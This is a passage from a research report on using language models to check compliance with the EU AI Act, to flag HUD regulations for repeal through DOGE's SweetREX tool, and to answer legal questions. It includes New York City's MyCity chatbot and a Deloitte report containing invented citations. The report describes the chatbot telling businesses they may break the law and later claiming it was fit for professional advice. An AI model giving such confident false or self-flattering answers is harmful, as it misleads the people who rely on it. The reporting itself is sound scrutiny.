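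Half of the models erred mostly by rating systems as more compliant than the experts did. A company relying on such a rating might sell a system that breaks the law. The worst was o3 mini, which scored 65 excerpts too high and only two too low. It could not score above the experts where they gave a 5, the top score, which they did in 31% of their ratings. If the medians followed the same pattern, o3 mini scored nearly four in five of the remaining excerpts too high.

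Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" reduced its average overrating from 0.46 points to 0.13, but increased its average distance from the experts' scores from 0.56 points to 0.64. The new prompt therefore also made it too strict on some systems it had judged correctly. Withholding the text of the Act increased both the overrating and the distance.

Many of these differences would not change a decision. If scores of 4 and 5 count as a pass and lower scores as a fail, o3 has an F1 score of 0.903, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.911, although o3 has the fewest exact matches of any model. Its mistakes seldom turned a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass. o3 mini scored only 0.736 on the same measure.

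### What the test leaves out

The documents are easier to judge than real ones in one respect. Marino and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini not to create violations that consist of lies or missing details in the documentation, so every violation should be visible on the page. SafeRoute's makers, for example, openly record that their data underrepresents poorer neighbourhoods. A real company might not notice such a problem, or might leave it out, and a model that reads only the documentation could not then find it. The legal raters found the excerpts plausible, with a median rating of 4 out of 5, but they judged whether each one resembled real documentation, not whether real companies are this candid.

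The test also specifies which article the model should apply. Every system in it is high-risk, and no excerpt requires the model to identify that a different duty applies. Models have the same advantage in LegalBench, where the prompt usually supplies the rule.

Three raters per excerpt are too few to settle what the Act requires, and more might not settle it either. When the team built the test, courts had not interpreted the Act, and the technical standards detailing its requirements were missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The tested models are also old, and newer ones may match the raters more closely.

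Marino and colleagues warn that developers could write their documentation to please an automated checker, though they did not test how well this works. A company with access to the same model could run each draft through it and keep rewording until the score improved, without changing its AI system. In the experiments on insurance disputes, a change of wording often changed a model's verdict, which suggests that this could work. A human assessor can ask follow-up questions or request the source code, which makes a polished document less useful for hiding problems.

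### ComplianceAtlas: finding missing controls

Companies also use questionnaires to check compliance. For example, a compliance officer asks how long the company keeps a system's logs, and engineers reply with a short answer and some evidence. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) at the travel technology company Amadeus describe a tool that reads the replies and lists what is missing.

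In their paper, a "gap" is a control that the company lacks, such as a way for staff to override the system, not a risk that no law covers. Each gap exists only because the law applies and the company has not met its requirements. A summary that reports "five gaps under the AI Act" could easily mislead a policymaker who expects the other meaning.

The tool detects 20 types of gap in four areas: accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight. It applies fixed rules first, then uses a language model for the harder cases.

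1. For each answer, the rules look for phrases that indicate a control is missing, such as "no automated monitoring", and for phrases that indicate it exists. Words such as "roadmap" or "partially" stop the tool from accepting a "yes" at face value.
2. If a rule finds a gap, a language model writes a sentence explaining it from the evidence.
3. If no rule applies and the answer is ambiguous, the model chooses from the 20 types.
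4. The model then reads all the answers together and removes any gap that another answer clearly disproves.
5. A second stage ranks possible fixes from a catalogue.

Rules work well for some checks. The Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, so the program checks this by comparing two numbers. It got every case of this kind right, while a simple search system that matched answers to catalogue entries by meaning scored an F1 of only 0.23 on the same type of gap.

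Driouich and colleagues tested the tool on 41 answers about nine AI systems. A compliance expert and an engineering expert had identified 37 gaps in the answers.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplianceAtlas | 0.800 | 0.865 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o with a few examples | 0.453 | 0.649 | 0.533 |

These figures imply that ComplianceAtlas found 32 of the 37 gaps and raised eight false alarms, while GPT-4o found 24 and raised about 29. In one case that ComplianceAtlas missed, the company wrote that it tracked a quality measure, but the measure was only "computed offline". The tool correctly reported the lack of testing in real conditions but not the lack of monitoring after launch.

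The test is small and may overstate how well the tool works. Driouich and colleagues checked their gap types against real questionnaires while drawing up the list, and do not say that the test used different ones. They also did not formally measure how often the two experts agreed. The answers contained almost as many gaps as there were questions, so the test is weak evidence of how many false alarms the tool would raise at a company that already has most controls in place. The comparison model, GPT-4o, is also old.

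In early tests, the step that removes disproved gaps cut false positives from 69% to 12%, but at an aggressive setting it also discarded about three in ten real gaps, lowering recall from 1.000 to 0.710.

Like AIReg-Bench, the tool assumes the company's account is true. If an engineer wrongly writes that staff can override the system, none of the tool's rules will catch the error. Driouich and colleagues warn of "false assurance" and want qualified people to review the results.

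### Which risk class a system belongs to

Both projects start with systems whose risk level is already known. In practice, a company has to work out the risk level first, and a mistake there makes the later checks pointless. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners using an online classification tool, notes that earlier analyses found that the rules are complex and require specialist knowledge.

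The most direct test of models on this task is *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* by Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026). They had a model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each intended to fit one of the four classes. A different, fairly small model, Mistral Small 3.2, then searched the Act and assigned a class to each description.

| Intended class | Descriptions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
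|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model did well on the two classes that the Act defines in detail, though it missed about ten of the 86 high-risk systems. Most of its errors were on the 99 systems meant to be minimal-risk. It recognised about 29 of these and put the other 70 or so in a higher class, usually "limited". A company that followed this advice would take on duties the Act does not impose on it, which is expensive but safer than putting a system in too low a class.

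Some of the 70 answers counted as errors may be correct. The reference answer is the class that Davvetas and colleagues asked the first model to write about, and they acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate the descriptions. They also counted a system as "limited" if it triggered either the transparency duties or Article 10. Article 10 is a requirement for high-risk systems, so the line between their two lowest classes does not match the Act. They present the experiment as a demonstration of their data, and it supports only rough conclusions about models.

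*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), an earlier project, found errors in the other direction. A model's classifications of 138 uses of AI matched those of the researchers and experts 90% of the time. In the 14 disputed cases, the model answered "low risk" when the experts thought the description contained too little information to decide. A company that described its product vaguely could therefore get a "low risk" answer when a lawyer would have asked for more detail.

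Exceptions are harder to test. A system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but this exception does not apply if the system profiles people. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked five specialist assistants and three general systems 110 questions about the Act. One question was whether a system that removes duplicate information for an Annex III use counts as high-risk. The graders wanted a clear "no" and gave a fail in 45 of 48 gradings, mostly for hedged answers such as "not necessarily". Hedging is defensible here because the answer could change if the system profiled people. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that the result may partly reflect the question writer's preference.

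The assistants got between about 62% and 90% of the questions fully right. Ansvar AI, the most accurate specialist product on the first attempt, scored 90.3%, only about one question ahead of GPT-5.5 with a basic search of the Act, which scored 89.4%. Nearly all the answers sounded professional, including those of the least accurate assistant, so a buyer can't judge these products by how their answers read. The grading covered only required points, so it could miss false statements added to a correct answer. The study's sponsor, regenold, is a regulatory company where some of the researchers work.

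### The wrong date: July 2026

In July 2026 the EU changed when the AI Act's main duties begin. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Rule | Before the amendment | Now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
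| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General application date | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Suppose a company that sells CV-sorting software asks a model in December 2026 whether it must already have the risk management system that Article 9 requires. A model that knows only the original Act will answer that the duty has applied since August, but under the amended Act it starts 16 months later than that. Looking up the citation would not expose the mistake, because Article 9 exists and describes the duty. The company has to check the amended version of the separate provision on dates.

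A model could also overcorrect and answer that the EU has postponed the whole Act. The National Law Review warns companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause, and *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the general application date did not change. The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025. A new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material began on 2 December 2026. If the CV company's software also chats with applicants, the duty to tell them they are dealing with a machine is not one of the postponed high-risk rules.

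*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) measured this kind of failure on other statutes, testing models on laws that legislatures had amended after the models' training data ended. Without access to sources, ChatGPT-5.1 got the outcome right about 40% of the time, and its legal reasoning was never correct. Many questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The models usually applied the old rule and rarely admitted doubt.

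Search tools help only if they find the new text, and they may return older guidance that gives the August 2026 deadline. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes research showing that outdated documents can make a model abandon a correct answer, although larger models did better if told when the old material stopped applying. Supplying the original Act and the amendment separately is also risky. In another study the paper cites, models asked to apply one amendment to a statute produced exactly the right text only half the time, and 21% of the time for a chain of amendments. Companies should give the model an official consolidated version and state its date.

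Anyone using a language model to check their own product against the Act may also need to tell it when the product went on sale. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that which version of a law governs depends on when the relevant events happened and when the law changed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, clarified the grace period for high-risk systems already on the market, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Identical products could therefore be subject to different duties if one went on sale earlier.

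Benchmarks go out of date as well. Virgolin and colleagues fixed their reference answers to the law as of 1 May 2026, but ran tests until mid-August. One of their questions depends on the old August deadline, so an assistant that found the amendment could have lost marks for applying it.

### Who answers for a mistake

Companies that use these tools remain responsible for their own compliance. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act leaves part of the assessment of a system's risk to the provider or deployer. Breaking the rules can bring large penalties. A contract might let a company recover some of its losses from the seller of a faulty checker, but the company would still have to answer to the regulator.

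The evidence supports using models to find problems before a lawyer does the final assessment. A model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seldom scored systems too high, suits this better than o3 mini, even though it will send some acceptable documents for review. A lawyer should also check a sample of the documents that pass, because a violation that the model misses may go unnoticed until a regulator finds it. The tools don't verify the documents and answers they are given, so someone has to confirm that the controls described in them exist.

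A company may also misunderstand its own role. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that under Article 25, a business becomes the provider of another firm's high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. Virgolin and colleagues asked about a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, adapts a licensed AI system and launches it under its own brand. The expected answer included the duties of both providers and deployers. Answers failed on this point in 39 of 48 gradings, and Pharos Labs' assistant, which ranked first overall, mentioned only the provider's duties.

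## Asking which US housing regulations the statutes require

Governments can also use language models to check their own regulations against the statutes they implement. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led, gave the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) a tool for this called SweetREX. It marked each section of HUD's regulations as "statutorily required" or not, and recommended deleting the sections it marked as not required.

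A "no" from SweetREX means that no statute requires the section. Like a gap claim, it depends on how complete the search was. A wrong "no" could lead HUD to repeal a rule that Congress ordered it to make.

Most of the public evidence comes from documents that HUD released to Democracy Forward, a legal group that has sued the Trump administration over its use of AI. The released file, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, contains the slides that DOGE used to promote the tool and a guide for the staff who reviewed its verdicts. The tool's name comes from Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*.

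### From verdict to drafted rule

DOGE's slides use a HUD ethics regulation, section 7501.104, as an example of the model's input. The section bars HUD employees, their spouses and their minor children from certain investments, including Federal Housing Administration debentures. With some exceptions, it also bars them from collecting federal rent subsidies on property they own. The slides don't include a verdict on this section, but if the tool marked it "no", the section would go through these steps.

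1. The software attaches the statutes that the regulation cites as its authority, which it downloads from the online US Code. The model compares the section with them, following more than 8,000 words of instructions.
2. The verdict and an explanation appear in a spreadsheet with one row per section.
3. Policy staff select AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE. AGREE confirms the deletion. DISAGREE keeps the section, but staff must explain why and then consider whether parts of it could go. EXCLUDE removes the section from the exercise, for example because another rulemaking already deals with it.
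4. Staff recommend a legal route, and a lawyer signs off. A notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites public comments first, suits controversial repeals. A direct final rule is faster and suits routine ones.
5. Someone uploads the spreadsheet. The software produces a marked-up copy of the regulation and drafts of both kinds of document, using the staff's explanations. Lawyers edit the drafts and send them to the White House office that reviews regulations.
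6. After the public has commented, the software groups the comments by argument. Lawyers choose the arguments they want in the final rule, and the software drafts it within minutes.

The first step limits what the tool can find. DOGE's slide on the model's inputs lists only the statutes that a regulation cites. The model would therefore miss a duty to make the rule that comes from an uncited statute or from a law that Congress never added to the US Code. The slide also does not mention court decisions. The ethics rules cite executive orders as authority too, and a president can order an agency to make a rule that no statute requires.

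### What a yes or no leaves out

Lawyers distinguish between rules that a statute requires and rules that it permits. Roughly, a statute requires a rule when it says an agency "shall" make one, and permits a rule when it says the agency "may". A regulation can relate to its statute in at least four ways.

| What the statute does | What happens if the agency deletes the section |
|---|---|
| Orders a rule with this content | The agency breaks the law |
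| Orders a rule on the subject but leaves the details to the agency | The agency must put something in its place |
| Permits a rule on the subject | The repeal can be lawful if the agency gives good reasons |
| Gives no authority for the rule | The repeal removes an unlawful rule |

A rule in either of the last two rows gets a "no." Repealing a rule that has no authority corrects a legal error, but repealing one that the statute permits is a policy choice. The ethics section probably belongs in the third row, because the laws it cites deal with federal employees' conduct in general. Deleting the section would not break a statute, but HUD's staff could then profit from the programmes they run.

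The second row causes a different problem, because the answer depends on the other sections. In an invented example, Congress orders HUD to set safety standards for the homes it subsidises, and HUD writes 30 sections on handrails, wiring, windows and so on. No statute mentions handrails, so a model could reasonably mark that section "no", and it could do the same for the other 29. Each answer would be defensible alone, but if HUD repealed all 30 sections, it would have no safety standards and would violate the statute. A tool that judges one section at a time can easily miss this.

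DOGE knew that an agency might need a rule that no statute requires. In July 2025 Hannah Natanson and colleagues reported in the Washington Post on a slide presentation that classified 50% of all federal regulations as not required by law, 38% as required, and 12% as not required but needed by the agency. The Post could not tell how DOGE arrived at these figures. In the HUD spreadsheet, though, the tool gave only a YES or NO verdict, and staff had to argue that HUD needed a rule.

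### The nine criteria

DOGE gave reviewers nine criteria for judging regulations, which it said it had derived from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and Executive Order 14219. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court held in 2024 that courts may not defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous. In the executive order, President Trump told agencies to look for unlawful and burdensome regulations.

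| | The tool flags a regulation that | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute | Legal test |
| 2 | raises serious constitutional concerns | Legal test |
| 3 | rests on power that Congress handed over without a guiding principle | Legal test |
| 4 | settles a major social, political or economic issue without clear authorisation | Legal test |
| 5 | costs private parties more than the public appears to gain | Policy preference |
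| 6 | holds back innovation or economic development | Policy preference |
| 7 | places undue burdens on small or private businesses | Policy preference |
| 8 | only repeats the statute | Drafting preference |
| 9 | classifies people by race, whatever the intent | Part legal, part policy |

The question at the top of the spreadsheet column was whether a statute requires the rule, but the four legal tests all concern whether the agency had the authority to make it. A section can therefore pass all four tests and still get a "no".

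DOGE described criteria 5 to 7 as matters of "high-level policy". They do not concern what the statute says, and the model had little to judge them by, since the slide on its inputs lists statutes but no economic data. According to another slide, a fuller analysis of economic effects would follow in about a month. A judgment that a rule costs too much would therefore have rested mostly on what the model learned in training.

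Criterion 8 can conflict with criterion 1, because a rule that repeats the statute's words fails criterion 8, but one that departs from them may fail criterion 1. Deleting a rule that only repeats the statute does less harm than other deletions because the statute still applies, though a landlord or tenant would have to look in two places. Criterion 9 is stricter than the Constitution, under which courts have allowed some racial classifications that serve a compelling purpose and are narrowly drawn.

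An agency that repeals a rule because the law forbids it must be right about the law, while an agency that repeals a lawful rule because it costs too much must defend that judgment with evidence. If the draft gives a legal reason for a decision that was really about cost, a judge who rejects that reason may strike down the repeal.

A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that a model could not make reasoned judgments under *Loper Bright*, because the decision is vague about how Congress can give agencies discretion. That may be too pessimistic about newer models, which do well at applying a stated rule when they have the relevant cases and both sides' arguments. But the released documents don't show that SweetREX received either.

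### Default settings and the burden of explanation

DOGE told HUD's staff to treat the proposed deletions as "the default case" and to note any disagreement, so rejecting a deletion took more work than accepting it.

| Reviewer's decision | What DOGE asked for |
|---|---|
| Delete, as the tool advised | Select AGREE |
| Delete, against the tool's advice | Select DISAGREE and write about one sentence |
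| Keep, as the tool advised | Select AGREE, then look for parts to delete |
| Keep, against the tool's advice | Select DISAGREE, write three or four sentences, then look for parts to delete |

Keeping a section took more work than deleting it, and led to a further search for clauses to cut. Staff could delete a section that the tool had marked as required, with only a one-sentence explanation, if they thought the tool had got the law wrong or "for another reason". DOGE also asked staff to flag deletions the tool had missed and to make substantive rewrites only as a last resort.

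There is a case for making officials defend old rules, since agencies seldom repeal their own regulations without pressure, and three or four sentences are not much to ask for a rule that costs people money. The imbalance is harder to justify on the legal question, because whether a statute requires a rule does not depend on who has to write the explanation. A reviewer who doubted a "no" but had hundreds of rows to get through had a reason to leave it unchanged.

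Agencies also faced other pressure to cut regulations. An order that President Trump issued soon after taking office required them to eliminate ten regulations for each new one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). DOGE promised in a slide that the tool would make this ratio easy to meet. One of three people involved in the effort told the Post that the White House wanted their agency "higher on the leader board".

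The instructions to the model may also have biased it towards deletion. One slide is titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", but HUD withheld its contents under an exemption for internal deliberations, so outsiders can't tell how high the threshold was. As the insurance disputes showed, small changes in wording can change a model's verdict. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, recommends in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that officials avoid prompts that contain the desired conclusion. He also wants reviewers to see the prompts behind any output they review.

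### Evidence on accuracy

According to the slides the Post obtained, the tool completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks. Three HUD employees confirmed that an AI tool had reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations or more. HUD's spokesperson said the department had made no final decisions, so DOGE's "decisions" were probably recommendations.

The only direct evidence of errors is one anonymous employee's account. The employee said the tool had reported in several places that the people who drafted HUD's regulations had misunderstood the law, but that in a couple of those places "the AI read the language wrong" and the regulation was correct. Each error concerned HUD's authority, the subject of the first criterion, and favoured deleting the regulation. The account shows that the tool made mistakes but not how often, and the employee may have noticed only the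 mistakes in rules they knew well.

Neither HUD nor DOGE has published an error rate. The closest measurements come from the comparison of state unemployment laws, where even the best tool made dozens of mistakes, but that test used different questions and a different system. HUD's spreadsheets could supply a rough estimate because they record each time staff rejected a verdict. Someone would have to read the staff's explanations as well as count the DISAGREE answers, because staff were to select DISAGREE both when the tool had misread the statute and when they thought HUD needed the rule. The estimate would still miss every error that staff accepted.

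A small error rate would matter at the scale DOGE planned. By DOGE's own figures, there are 200,000 federal regulations, and statutes require 38% of them. If the tool wrongly marked 5% of the required ones as "no" and made no other mistakes, it would mislabel 3,800 regulations.

- Required regulations: 200,000 × 0.38 = 76,000
- Required regulations marked "no": 76,000 × 0.05 = 3,800
- All "no" answers: 124,000 + 3,800 = 127,800

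About one in 34 of the "no" answers would be wrong. A reviewer who checked them one by one would find the tool nearly always right, and might well stop before reaching the mistakes.

The mistakes would also be hard to spot because a "no", like any claim that the law has a gap, comes with no provision for a reviewer to check. Ascher argues that agencies should not use a model's output when checking it takes as much work as doing the analysis. His example is a lawyer who can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision but not whether it fits all relevant precedent. By that standard, SweetREX is better suited to confirming that a statute requires a rule than to establishing that no statute does, yet DOGE used its "no" answers to propose deletions.

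### Time saved and time left for review

According to the Post's documents, repealing 100,000 regulations would take 3.6 million hours under the usual process, or 36 hours each. DOGE claimed that the tool would save 93% of that labour, which would leave about two and a half hours for each regulation.

DOGE also told staff in its slides that they had full control over which regulations stayed, and promised that lawyers would edit every draft. HUD's spokesperson said the aim was to add to the staff's judgment, not to replace it. James Burnham, DOGE's former chief attorney, told the Post that AI was a logical way to make progress on deregulation within one presidential term. Speed mattered because officials generally have to write a new regulation to overturn an old one, which typically takes a year, according to Government Executive (2025), a news outlet for federal managers.

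Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which favours deregulation, argues in *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) that AI is well suited to searching the federal code for rules that duplicate one another or depart from their statutes, so that staff know where to look. It also warns that agencies usually cannot correct the reasoning they publish with a final rule, and that a court could strike down a rule over an error that would have been easy to fix.

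Whether staff could decide, as promised, depends on how much time they had. A released slide allots lawyers 1.2 hours per section with the tool, all for drafting and handling comments, compared with 30 hours without it. In both cases it gives lawyers no time to research what the statute requires, presumably because DOGE counted that as the policy staff's work. If the two sets of slides count the same way, policy staff would have a little over an hour per section to check the legal finding, decide whether HUD needed the rule, and write an explanation. At that pace, the 1,083 HUD sections would have taken about 17 people two weeks of full-time work.

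The figures for public comments look even less realistic. On the slide, lawyers take 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, to analyse and respond to more than 100,000 comments with the tool, and 10 hours without it. The former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the work often took weeks, even on rules the department wanted out quickly, so the 10-hour baseline is unrealistic too. Sorting comments is still one of the better uses of AI in rulemaking. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel in July 2026 that contractors used to photocopy comments and cut them up by topic, and that software now does this quickly and rather well.

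The people who spoke to the Post said DOGE's firings had left agencies without enough employees to write the notices that repeal rules. A tool that drafts notices would help with that shortage, but the firings would also leave fewer people who know the statutes well enough to catch a wrong verdict.

### What happened afterwards

DOGE planned to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 20, 2026. In 2026, a source familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, shows whether HUD has written or rescinded any rule because of SweetREX. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether it had used the tool, and its public inventory of AI systems does not list SweetREX.

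HUD has continued to change its rules. In June 2026 it proposed letting builders transport the upper floors of a manufactured home without a permanent steel frame (McNamara, 2026, *HUD to update manufactured home definition, cut requirements*). No public information connects that proposal with SweetREX, but the public would have no way to tell if there were a connection.

The lawsuits so far seek records, so they have not tested any repeal. Democracy Forward sued HUD and three other agencies for documents on AI and deregulation. In their answer of January 30, 2026, the agencies, including the federal personnel office (OPM), admitted that they had not decided on the requests when they were sued, but denied breaking the law (OPM, 2026). Democracy Forward has separately sued HUD and the State Department for records.

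If someone challenges a repeal, the court will ask whether the agency's reasons connect the evidence to the decision. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, argues in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that this connection will be difficult to show when nobody can say how the system reached its answer. A 2026 essay on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, says agencies should disclose at least how the model was trained. For a tool like SweetREX, the 8,000 words of instructions would probably be more useful to a judge than training details, because they set the standard that each regulation had to meet.

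Other agencies have adopted similar tools. Democracy Forward says that the White House budget office has rolled out a version of SweetREX for planning deregulation, and that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to pick guidance documents to repeal. Ascher reports that the Treasury has listed a tool that identifies regulations for rescission. DOGE claimed in its slides that AI wrote all of the deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but the Post could not confirm this. The Transportation Department plans to draft new rules with Google's Gemini, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*.

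Some of these uses are easier to check than others. In 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used AI to find archaic language and references to defunct provisions, which a lawyer can confirm by looking them up. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants counted as diversity programmes, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, which left almost no room for a reason.

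### State programmes

States have also used AI to cut their rules. Ohio began doing so before DOGE existed, and its officials have reported the results mainly as words removed from the state's code. A word count does not show whether the tool was right about the rules it picked out.

The Stanford search of fifty states' codes did measure accuracy, at least in part, against California's own list of reports. Its task was also easier, because it is usually clear from a section itself whether it orders an agency to write a report. Whether any statute requires a regulation depends on texts that the tool may never have received. Maryland's officials reviewed the results before deciding how many reports to cut, whereas DOGE set its 50% target before most agencies had begun.

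## Advice to businesses, ministries and legislators

HUD's staff had the job of checking SweetREX's verdicts, but other model output about the law has reached people with less reason to doubt it. They include business owners using a New York City website and an Australian ministry that had paid consultants for a finished report. Two research teams have also tested models on work that legislators' advisers do. One built a tool to look for missing legislation, and the other asked models to write the official case for a bill.

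### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City announced a chatbot on its MyCity website that would use more than 2,000 city web pages to answer business owners' questions. The city promised that the chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI services, would help owners follow the rules and avoid fines. The news outlet The Markup tested it with ordinary business questions and published the results in March 2024 in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. The table compares two of the answers, as Quartz quoted them, with the law.

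| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual law |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employer take part of a worker's tips? | "Yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips" | New York Labor Law section 196-d forbids it |
| Do landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance? | "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance" | The city's Human Rights Law requires it, with narrow exceptions |

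Both laws have exceptions, but they are too narrow to make the answers correct. The tips law, published by the New York State Senate as *Section 196-D Gratuities*, lets a waiter share tips with a busboy and does not cover tips for checking hats and coats, but an ordinary restaurant owner still cannot take a share. According to the NYC Commission on Human Rights' *Lawful Source of Income*, a landlord may refuse housing vouchers for a room in a home shared with the landlord's family, or for an unadvertised unit in a two-family building where the family lives. Neither housing exception applies if the home is publicly assisted.

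The chatbot also said that restaurants could refuse cash, although the city had banned this in 2020. It said there were "no restrictions on the amount of rent" a landlord could charge, but many New York apartments are rent-stabilized. In nearly all the reported errors, the chatbot missed a law that applied, and in several it said outright that no such law existed. The reporters were looking for answers that advised breaking the law, though, so their findings do not show how often the chatbot invented duties for owners.

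The chatbot's answer about tips cited city information on payroll and tip reporting. That looks like the error Westlaw's tool made about food stamps in Alaska, where it relied on text about a related subject. The answer about cash is a different kind of mistake. A system that searches a fixed set of pages can report that they mention no such rule, but the chatbot said the city had none.

Asking twice was not a reliable check. One Markup reporter got the correct answer about vouchers, but ten of the outlet's staff asked the same question and all got the wrong answer. Quartz asked both questions in the table and got the right answer on vouchers but a similar wrong answer on tips.

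New York Mayor Eric Adams kept the city's chatbot online and promised to fix it. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the city added a warning not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The warning didn't help business owners tell which answers were false, and the chatbot often gave no links they could check.

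Almost two years later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) still found problems. The chatbot first told auditors that it had no information on business trash disposal, then answered in detail when they repeated the question. It also failed to answer a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when they wrote "5 year old kid". The auditors noted that this could disadvantage people who speak English as a second language.

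The technology office replied that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of question-and-response records instead of the number of questions users asked. Dividing by questions, they calculated weekly accuracy of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Neither calculation shows how well the chatbot answered legal questions, because users also asked about things like trash collection and the office had judged the answers itself.

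The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025 people asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 of them rated an answer, 50 negatively. The auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction, while the office counted the complaints as about 2% of all responses. Both figures omit the most dangerous answers, because an owner who believes a false statement of the law has no reason to complain.

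In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that ending it could save the city around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the earlier coverage and brought it to him. By February 4 the city had taken the chatbot down. Nobody knows whether any business broke the law because of the chatbot.

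### A false quotation in a report for the Australian government

From December 2024 to June 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that Australia uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid for the review under a A$440,000 contract. The final report was dated July 4, 2025, and the department told Region, a Canberra news site, that it had published the review on August 14.

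The report quoted "Justice Davis" in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 case about Robodebt, the government scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare money back. According to the quotation, a decision-maker must be satisfied on the evidence that someone owes a debt. The judge's name was Davies, and the court's orders contain neither the quoted words nor the paragraphs, 25 and 26, cited for them. The report also gave *Amato* the reference number of an unrelated migration case in three places. The quoted principle is believable, so a reader who knew the case only by name would have had little reason to doubt the quotation.

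These details come from emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information law. The same file contains a later check of each reference in the report. The checkers marked many as accurate but could not find several reports and articles. One footnote cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act, and the checkers noted that there was no content under those numbers. If they were right, the report cited an invented provision to the department that helps administer the system. Another footnote credited a real legal scholar, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book that the checkers marked for review. Beside it they listed an article she had written with two colleagues.

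Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors and alerted the media, according to Newsday (2025). The department learned of the problems with *Amato* when a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent it questions. In a corrected version dated September 26, Deloitte disclosed that it had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which it said were meant to fill "traceability and documentation gaps". RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reproduces the newspaper's story, adds that the department had licensed the model and hosted it on its own cloud system.

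According to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*, Deloitte did not directly attribute the errors to AI. It has not published what it asked the model to do. Rudge called the errors hallucinations. This is the most likely explanation, because GPT-4o and similar models often invent believable quotations with precise references, but there is not enough public evidence to be sure.

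Deloitte refunded A$97,587, or 22% of the contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release in which the Australian Greens recount what the Finance Department told a Senate hearing. On October 14 Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and accepted that its staff had not followed its review processes. A month later Fortune (2025) reported that another Deloitte report, for a government in Canada, also contained invented research.

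In its corrected *Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte maintained that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed that the substance was unchanged. This is plausible for findings about the software, which Deloitte could base on interviews and internal documents, but harder to accept for statements of law. If a legal conclusion stays the same after the authority cited for it turns out not to exist, either other sources support the conclusion or Deloitte never relied on the citation, and readers of the first version could not tell which.

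### Searching transport law for gaps

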